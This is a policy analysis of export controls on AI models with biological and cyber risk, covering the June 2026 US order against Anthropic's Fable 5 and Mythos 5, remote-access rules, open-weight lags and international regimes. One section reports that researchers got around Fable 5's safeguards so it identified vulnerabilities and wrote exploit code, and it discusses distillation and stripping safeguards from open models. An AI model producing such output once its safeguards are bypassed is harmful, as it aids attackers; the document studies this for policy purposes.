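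Sequence data is also only part of the concern. The troubleshooting ability that worries safety testers presumably comes largely from papers, textbooks and general reasoning skill, and no government could sensibly list every model trained on biology papers. Inspectors would also struggle to verify what data a model was trained on, because the weights contain no readable copy of it and anyone who holds them can train the model further on something else. Officials would have to rely on the developer's records, backed by penalties for false ones. They rely on exporters' statements about end users in much the same way, but they can check those statements by visiting the end user.

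### Measuring what the model can do

A capability test would address the danger directly. It would apply equally to small specialised tools and large language models, and would not become outdated as developers learned to train more efficiently. The Australia Group's list offers a precedent, since it defines peptide synthesisers by how much they can make rather than how they are built.

The institutions for such testing partly exist. Companies test their own models, and the US government has evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 the centre judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A government body can evidently compare models, including foreign ones, soon after their release. But the centre was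 judging general ability, and a licensing decision would need a precise threshold for how much a model can help with weapons design.

Present tests are not precise enough to support a control threshold based on scores. If the 156 questions in OpenAI's troubleshooting test are a fair sample of those that testers might have asked, Astra's score of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A list entry set at 50 per cent could therefore not reliably separate Astra from a model that was noticeably better or worse. Many more questions would narrow the margin, but they would not show which score is dangerous. Officials would also have to keep the questions secret, so that developers could not train on them, and replace them periodically. Exporters would therefore be unable to see the test that determined whether their products were controlled.

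A score also depends on how the test is run. A model may refuse a question it could answer, do better with specialised software, or improve when the tester phrases the question differently. Unlike a synthesiser's capacity, a model's measured ability can rise after export with no change to the weights, because someone has found a better way to use it. A large company could test repeatedly, but a university group with a new protein model could not easily do so. The group would need biosecurity specialists and sensitive reference material just to learn whether it had to apply for a licence.

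### Combining the definitions, or naming the model

Each definition has different weaknesses, so a workable entry would probably use them in sequence. Data and compute could serve as a simple first test, which developers could apply themselves. If a tool was trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, the government would have to evaluate it before its developer sent the weights abroad. Only a model that did unusually well on a dangerous task would need a licence. ProGen2 and other small tools would still not be covered, which is a real gap, but closing it would mean evaluating a large share of academic computational biology.

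General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because no property of their training separates those that contain too much knowledge about weapons from the rest. Officials could instead evaluate the few most capable models and list any dangerous ones by name. The June 2026 order to Anthropic worked this way, naming Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But as the National Law Review points out, the letter was unpublished, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Other developers could not learn from it what would make their own models subject to control. Listing a model by name also doesn't cover its next version, so officials would have to decide again with each release.

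A published, temporary listing would be better than a letter. BIS could list the model in the same series as the satellite imagery software, state its technical reasons, and let the entry lapse after a year unless the model still stood out from other models. Getting other countries to agree would take longer, as it did for peptide synthesisers, and AI models change much faster than those machines did.

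## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Restricting a model by name works only if the developer does something that counts as an export. Sending the weights to a data centre abroad is plainly an export. But most users of the leading models only send questions to a server, often in the United States, and receive answers. For years BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software in this way was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view and required Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models.

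### What BIS told the cloud industry

The older view comes from advisory opinions, letters in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains to a company how the rules apply to its business. BIS (2009) decided that companies renting out computing power over the internet exported nothing, because they sent the customer no goods, software or technology. They therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer abroad used the rented computers to produce controlled data, the provider was not the exporter of that data either.

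In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to a provider's foreign network staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. It said that a provider that was not an exporter could not make a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if he exports nothing in the ordinary sense.

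The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It dealt with finished programs that people use on a server without downloading them. Some of this was encryption software that an American company would need a licence to send to certain foreign governments. The bureau replied that officials of those governments could use the software on an American server without a licence, because no copy left the server.

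Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in 2026, according to Mayer Brown's lawyers on Mondaq. But the opinions protect an AI company less than they seem to, because each rests on the facts one company described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. BIS also said that the rule against assisting weapons programmes applied to cloud services, so a provider that knew it was directly assisting a biological weapons programme would need a licence even if it exported nothing.

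BIS added in the 2014 letter that there "may be export of technology" when a foreigner uses software in the cloud, even though there is no export of software. This mattered little for most programs of the time, because users got back their own data in processed form, but a language model can give users information they never had. The opinions are therefore good authority that a foreign user does not receive the model, but they leave open whether the user receives controlled technology in the model's answers.

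### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

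Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. This applied to foreign persons inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, although the EAR does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company could not reliably check nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

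The dispute was about cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons were not part of either side's account of it. The case is a precedent for restricting hosted models, but it provides no evidence of how much they help with weapons design.

A second letter, on 26 June, dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that the change covered those organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos again. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick's statement that the other requirements would "remain in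 effect until further notice".

The government almost certainly reversed the order in full, although S&P Global (2026) still described the reversal as partial in mid-July. In his 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July.

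The confusion probably arose because users did not all regain access to Mythos at once. On 30 June only the approved American organisations had access again. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to readmit its other partners, some of them foreign, although export law no longer required a licence to do so. The controls on both models had lasted 18 days.

The government attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

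### Did the law allow it?

The letter of 12 June relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

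Neither fits well. A rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries does not obviously justify stopping a Canadian programmer from using a chatbot. The Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq accept that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials some reason to fear foreign intelligence services, but they find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere and claim to be Canadian, but he can also claim to be American, so the argument supports checking identities more than excluding foreigners. As for emerging technologies, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out.

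It is harder to say what Anthropic exports when it answers a foreign user. Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls. A foreign engineer who works with the weights at Anthropic's office probably receives technology, and the company may need a licence to let her do so. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never see them.

The government can restrict those users as well only if it treats access to a running model as a "release" of the technology inside it. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a reason to doubt that this works by comparing a hosted model with object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The essay argues that access to a model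 should likewise not count as a release just because a user might copy the model through its answers.

The comparison is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the United States, the only people the deemed-export rule covers. It is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export of software. For users abroad, Anthropic would do better to cite the 2014 opinion, under which software that stays on the server has not left the country.

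The government would probably point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. A laboratory that succeeds gets much of what it would have gained from the weights, so there is a real case for treating distillation as a transfer of technology. But distillation takes systematic questioning on a large scale. The risk would justify limits on how much one customer may ask, or a ban on supplying rival laboratories, but it has little to do with ordinary uses such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

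The government's best case starts from the idea that an individual answer can be controlled technology, which BIS partly conceded in 2014. This case does not depend on distillation. If Fable's filters could not reliably block such answers, any foreign account might obtain them, and nobody could tell in advance which questions would produce them. A temporary ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution until Anthropic had fixed the filters. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

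The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the finding was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every other model it had tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability.

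Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government gave no official explanation at the time. Based on public information, the precaution looks out of proportion to the flaw. A theory based on the models' answers also fits poorly with a letter that named only the models.

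The government would have a stronger legal case if it were worried about biological or chemical weapons. The rule on support by US persons covers services as well as exports, so officials would not have to show that an answer released anything. Even this rule would not easily justify barring every foreigner from using a model, since most have no connection with a weapons programme.

Sanctions law is another possible route, because the Treasury can forbid a service without calling it an export. BIS reminded cloud companies in 2009 that they might need a Treasury licence to serve certain people and countries, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The Treasury would still have to overcome the exemption for informational materials.

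### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

No court has decided whether using a model over the internet is an export. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of the company's developers were Canadians working from Canada who had lost access to the model central to their work. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

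Legion asked the judge to set the order aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that it also planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have been hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most review under that law. The argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act itself was more promising.

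Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the suit within days of the order's withdrawal. The government therefore never had to defend its view that access is an export, and no ruling prevents it from acting on that view again. A future order might also escape a ruling if officials lift it after two or three weeks.

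Congress did not learn much more. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what the factual basis for the order was, who had done the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

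S&P Global reports that at a House budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, denied acting on a phone call and said that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, had done that work. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their agreement to impose a licence requirement by letter.

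An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat of another letter thus presses companies to join an arrangement that Congress never made compulsory. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, at the government's request.

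The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the legal uncertainty by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used. The bill alone proves little, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. The critics' stronger evidence is that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change.

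### What the November rule changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The rule is meant to stop them from getting round the chip controls this way.

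Under US rules, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips or servers abroad if they know the equipment is going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of chip capacity. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

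A data centre operator that already has the chips also needs a licence before it puts them to a prohibited use, even if it had no part in importing them. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies on a significant scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate new content.

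WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, since the rule seems to regulate a service that BIS said in 2009 was outside the EAR. The government has a better argument here than it had in June, because the chips are listed items that have physically left the United States, and BIS has long attached conditions to what buyers do with such items. No comparable item leaves the country when Anthropic answers a question from a server in Virginia.

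The rule therefore changes little for hosted models. It does not require a licence to answer a foreign user's question, and it does not cover a model that runs on chips inside the United States. It could affect models indirectly. WilmerHale reads it as applying when a data centre abroad rents computing power to a permitted customer that then trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company. A developer that uses exported chips in Singapore to serve China on a large scale may have to consider it. But the volume of computing triggers the rule, whatever the model can do. Now that the control-list entry for model weights is gone, BIS has no published rule aimed at AI models themselves and would presumably have to rely on another letter.

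The limit is also too high to stop a restricted company from renting enough computing power to train a biological design tool. On the assumptions used earlier to compare training compute, about 640 H100s, which is below the limit, could train a model the size of Evo 2 in 100 days, and most biological design tools need far fewer. The rule was written to slow the development of very large general-purpose models, and the limit is low for that purpose. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the limit without a licence, as a low-volume order.

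### Fast but imprecise

The Commerce Department imposed the June order three days after the models' release, and Anthropic cut off access within hours. By comparison, the Australia Group took about six years to list peptide synthesisers. The provider of a hosted model can stop every user at once, so acting fast has a benefit that no control on published files can offer. But BIS moved quickly partly by skipping steps that might have exposed a mistake, such as a written account of the evidence or a review by other agencies.

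The order was meant to exclude foreigners but excluded everyone, because a website can usually estimate a user's location but can't determine their nationality. BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not need to ask about nationality, so they had little reason to build systems that could check it at short notice.

Duncan reports that officials had considered export controls earlier, in the spring of 2026, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that company's access, and the government held off. Removing one known customer resolved the concern without affecting anyone else. The list attached to the second June letter was similarly narrow, and it was practical because Mythos already had a small number of identified users.

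The order harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. CEPA argues that it hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites similar complaints, along with calls outside the United States for less dependence on American technology. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could keep away the researchers a company needs to fix the flaw. Most of these claims come from opponents of the order, and 18 days is too short to measure a loss of trust. But the order did disrupt companies like Legion, which had done nothing wrong.

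In return, the government got a new filter and a promise of cooperation. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If other models could already do what Fable did, the filter did little to hinder attackers. The commitments about future models may matter more, but Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years before the order and might have agreed to much of this anyway.

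A similar order on a specialised biological design tool would probably be less disruptive, provided that its developer had never released the weights. Such a tool might have a few thousand users, mostly at universities and drug companies that the provider could identify in advance. Officials could then exclude particular customers without cutting off the rest.

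## Can controls reach open models and developers outside the regimes?

The two large gaps in export controls on AI are open-weight models and developers in countries outside the regimes. The provider of a hosted design tool can exclude a customer it distrusts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, because every user then has a complete copy. Developers in countries outside a regime don't have to follow its rules. The gaps overlap, since several of the best open-weight language models come from China, which does not belong to the Australia Group.

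Export law generally treats openly released weights as published. A government could change that, as BIS did for gun files, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion, according to the National Law Review. Deleting the originals from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, would leave those copies working.

Controls can therefore work only before an open model is released, or on a closed model while no open model matches it. The longer a closed model stays ahead of open ones, the more a licence requirement on it can achieve.

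### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Individual scores have wide margins of error, so the average is more reliable than any one comparison.

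Epoch AI also puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If open developers improve at a similar pace, they may need longer than four months to match today's best closed model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have prepared its model for those. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Its data were imperfect, but the pattern is plausible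 because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

The lag also depends on the subject. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June, was about six months behind American models overall. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer hacking lag of six to seven months for a later model in the same series. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, also performed well below the leading models at hacking.

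| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | 4 months |
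| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A range of four to eight months is a fair summary for general-purpose models in 2026.

### What a few months are worth

A licence requirement for foreign users of a closed model can delay them only from the day it takes effect until an equally capable open model appears. Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January, the government requires a licence the same day, and an equally capable open model appears on 1 May. A capable user who could not get a licence loses four months. If officials take three months to impose the requirement, she loses at most one month, and she may already have got what she wanted from the closed model.

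A lasting order imposed as fast as the one on Anthropic's models could be in force for nearly all the time it takes open models to catch up. If a control took as long as the Australia Group's listing of peptide synthesisers, open models would catch up long before it began, even if they were eight months behind.

If the closed model already blocks most dangerous answers, the licence delays a weapons maker by less than the lag, because he gains little from access to that model and the open one may be the first version he can use freely. But some people will have to wait longer than the lag, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Someone afraid to rent a server might have to wait for a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that such models match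 the leading models of up to a year earlier.

A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute says the lag in hacking ability gives them a "short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, while the time needed for biological defences varies more. In four months, evaluators could find out what a new model can do, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could update the software that screens their orders. Developing a vaccine and producing enough of it would usually take longer.

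Delay also reduces risk directly by leaving less time for someone to misuse the model. In the invented example of 20 trained groups, a 1.4-fold uplift added 0.16 to the expected number of successes. If the groups spread their attempts evenly over ten years, the uplift would add 0.016 a year, and a four-month delay would prevent about 0.005, which is roughly a one in 190 chance of preventing an attack. If that attack would have killed a million people, the delay would save about 5,000 lives on average. The real numbers could be far smaller, and the calculation assumes that the control works perfectly. Still, it shows why even a four-month delay could justify a restriction that imposes little burden, if the model really does help trained groups.

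The benefit is much smaller against a patient state. A weapons programme planned to take five years would lose about 7 per cent of that time, and its scientists could do other work while they waited.

The lag between closed and open models can also change. Distillation may help open developers catch up. If so, denying rival laboratories chips or access to closed models would lengthen the lag. An article in Just Security goes further, calling for direct American action to "degrade China's AI developers". That might lengthen the lag more, but it would also make Chinese cooperation on dangerous models less likely.

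### Why biology may be different

Most of the tests behind these estimates measure programming, mathematics and general science, and the gap between open and closed models varies greatly among them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private programming test, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Claude Mythos Preview. Open models may have nearly caught up at explaining science while remaining well behind at long, practical tasks. But the leading models all score above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so the test can no longer separate them well.

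CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results reflect the model's safeguards more than its knowledge of biology. People who run the model themselves can remove those safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models and warns that these safeguards provide little practical security if capable open models answer freely.

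There may be no lag for specialised design tools, because developers often publish leading ones at once. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 advanced tools. They rated 13 "red", meaning of high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning that they should be examined case by case. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Eight of the red tools were fully open source, so a licence requirement would come too late for them.

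Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is a much larger survey that covers ordinary tools as well as advanced ones. It catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, mostly by universities. Only 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguards, and over half of those were leading general-purpose language models. Among the other models, 1.4 per cent, or about 17, had documented safeguards. Only 2.5 per cent of the 1,196 had a documented risk assessment.

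About half of the catalogue is tools for designing proteins or small molecules, and many of those probably need no safeguards, so these percentages do not show that nearly all biological AI is dangerously unprotected. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of the details, although its staff checked every report of a safeguard by hand. RAND's red list is a better guide to where safeguards matter, while Epoch AI's survey is more useful as evidence that developers rarely consider whether a tool needs safeguards before they publish it.

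The survey also shows that a model can be "open" in several ways. Developers had released the weights of only 23 per cent of the models, but they had shared the training data for 46 per cent and the training code for 28 per cent. Controlling the weights alone would not stop a group with the data and code from training its own copy, often cheaply. The largest biological models cost millions of dollars to train, but most are far smaller. Language models that can rebuild a tool from its published description, as OpenAI's Astra partly did in tests, would make copying even easier.

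The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left viral sequences out of the training data. This safeguard is weaker when a model is open because, as Epoch AI points out, a user who has the missing data can train the model on it. It therefore works best when the data are hard to get.

Epoch AI also thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power. A capable laboratory anywhere can catch up quickly if the best data are public, but a company that has collected its own experimental results could keep its lead for years. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, which keep their latest models for private use. Outsiders cannot measure how far ahead these companies are. A general lag of four months is therefore a poor guide to biology, where the lag might be zero for one tool and several years for another.

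### The case for open release

Biologists build on one another's models. About one in five of the models that Epoch AI catalogued were adapted from an existing one, and 58 of them were based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. If ESM-2 had been kept private, many of the developers of those 58 models might have had to train a model from scratch, pay for access or abandon the project. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) similarly notes that RAND's latest proposals would restrict some of the tools and data that are contributing to medical advances.

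Open release also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI, for example, could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without asking the company's permission. NTI notes that keeping biological tools private may prevent some misuse but makes it harder for others to see what the tools can do.

The risk of losing access to American models gives foreign users another reason to want open ones. At a summit in June 2026, days after the order to Anthropic, President Macron of France warned that the United States might damage other economies and its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A hospital in Nairobi that runs an open model on its own computers does not face that risk. It may also pay less, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

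These benefits are large, and for most biological tools they outweigh the risk of misuse. More than half of the tools in RAND's assessment were neither red nor amber, even though the assessment covered only advanced tools. Supporters of openness also argue, correctly, that a new open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available, but this argument does not apply to the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Nobody can reverse the release of such a model, so it is reasonable to ask the developer to have it tested before releasing it. The case for withholding the weights is strongest when the model would help people make a pathogen more dangerous and most legitimate users could do their work through hosted access.

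### Who is outside the Australia Group

A country could accept all of this and still have no power over developers in other countries. China and Russia are outside the Australia Group, as are many countries with growing biotechnology or AI industries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Russia belongs to the other three supplier regimes, and Brockmann notes that these have struggled to function since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Of the regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement has the most experience listing software, but it also works by consensus, so Russia could block an entry for AI models.

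Some countries outside the group also control exports. China has regulated exports of dual-use biological items since 2002, and Singapore has adopted the group's lists without joining. But a government outside the group decides for itself what to list and which exports to refuse, and it does not receive the members' denial notices.

The group had 30 member states by 1996 and grew further as the European Union expanded, but only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. After a country asks to be considered, the members decide by the silence procedure whether to open formal proceedings. They then examine its laws and decide on admission by consensus, so one member can keep a country out. The applicant must also make, export or tranship items on the group's lists. A country whose only relevant export was an AI model would not qualify unless the group listed such models.

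Admitting China would bring the main developer of open-weight language models into the discussion, but it would give China a veto over every new entry. China has shown little interest in strengthening groups of this kind. Brockmann expects China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses to make developing countries more suspicious of the regimes, and free AI models suit that campaign. Asking Kenya or Indonesia not to use a Chinese biology model would mean asking a country to give up a free tool on the advice of a group it doesn't belong to.

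Developers in other countries already depend on Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that the Emirati reasoning model K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore's main national model, SEA-LION, has moved to a Qwen base. Even if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, these countries could still develop the ones they have.

### What the group has done about AI

The Australia Group has discussed AI for at least three years but has said little about it in public. The chair's statement from the Australia Group (2024) names AI among the technologies that members discussed, along with DNA synthesis and automation. That year, members also revised the factors they consider when adding an item to the control lists, partly so that the lists could adapt to new technology. The group's 2025 and 2026 statements mention AI only to note its benefits and risks.

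None of the three statements announces a control on AI models, and the lists still seem to have no entry specific to them. The closest entry is the 2021 one for software that runs DNA synthesisers. The members' confidential discussions may have gone further. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) urged the group to give AI priority, but ten months later the public statement had hardly changed.

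This is presumably partly because the members have no good definition of a dangerous model. An entry would also have limited effect on open weights, because the group's rules exempt what is already in the public domain. To cover open weights, the members would have to agree on a definition, change that exemption, and then persuade their own scientists to accept the result.

### Rules that apply to almost every country

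United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member state, including those outside the export control regimes. It requires states to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or helping others do so. It also requires "appropriate" controls, including export controls, over "related materials".

Under Resolution 1540, "related materials" include equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A biological design tool could easily meet that test, but it must also be covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or appear on a national control list. The resolution therefore depends largely on lists that governments have already written. The Australia Group does not seem to have listed AI models, and the United States removed its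 entry for model weights in November 2026. On the most natural reading, the resolution does not currently require any country to control a general-purpose AI model.

That could change if a group or a government listed a model. An Australia Group entry would give its members a good argument that the model had become a related material everywhere. States outside the group would probably reply that they never agreed to its lists, and they could add that the resolution lets each country decide which controls are appropriate. It is less clear whether an entry on one country's national list would create duties for any other country, but it probably would not.

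The duty to forbid help with weapons is more useful because it does not depend on a list. A country would violate the resolution if it let a company knowingly use an AI model to help terrorists build weapons, wherever the model's weights came from. But the duty does not prevent open release, because publishing a model for everyone is not the same as knowingly helping a particular group. Enforcement is also weak. A Security Council committee collects information on what countries have done and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot punish a country that does nothing. Strengthening the resolution would need the consent of China and Russia, which both have vetoes.

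Both countries are also parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. At their 2022 review conference, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. One of its tasks is to develop a standing mechanism for reviewing advances in science and technology. In June 2026 the Australia Group was still calling for progress on it. Such a mechanism could give governments a common account of what biological AI can do, and China might trust its findings more than those of an American agency. But it would not license anything, and it would be slow to recommend restrictions because the convention's parties usually decide by consensus.

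The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has gone somewhat further. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have since set up a temporary working group on the subject. This work is also advisory, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A new nerve agent designed by an AI model would therefore be illegal. Inspectors might still struggle to find it, because their routine checks focus on listed chemicals and the plants that make them.

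### Smaller groups, and an agreement with China

Governments that cannot get consensus in a large regime can coordinate in a smaller group. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not listed. It waived many licence requirements for countries that adopted equivalent controls, as several allies did. Brockmann thinks American policy is moving further towards such arrangements and away from rules that apply equally to all destinations.

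A small group could act much faster on closed models, since the companies with the strongest ones are American. It could also agree to test unusually capable biological tools before their developers published them. But it would cover only its own developers. Of the biological models for which Epoch AI could identify the organisations involved, 29 per cent came from international collaborations. If a university in Boston could not publish a tool it had built with a partner in Shanghai, the partner might publish it. The group would need rules for joint projects, but strict ones could discourage cooperation unrelated to weapons.

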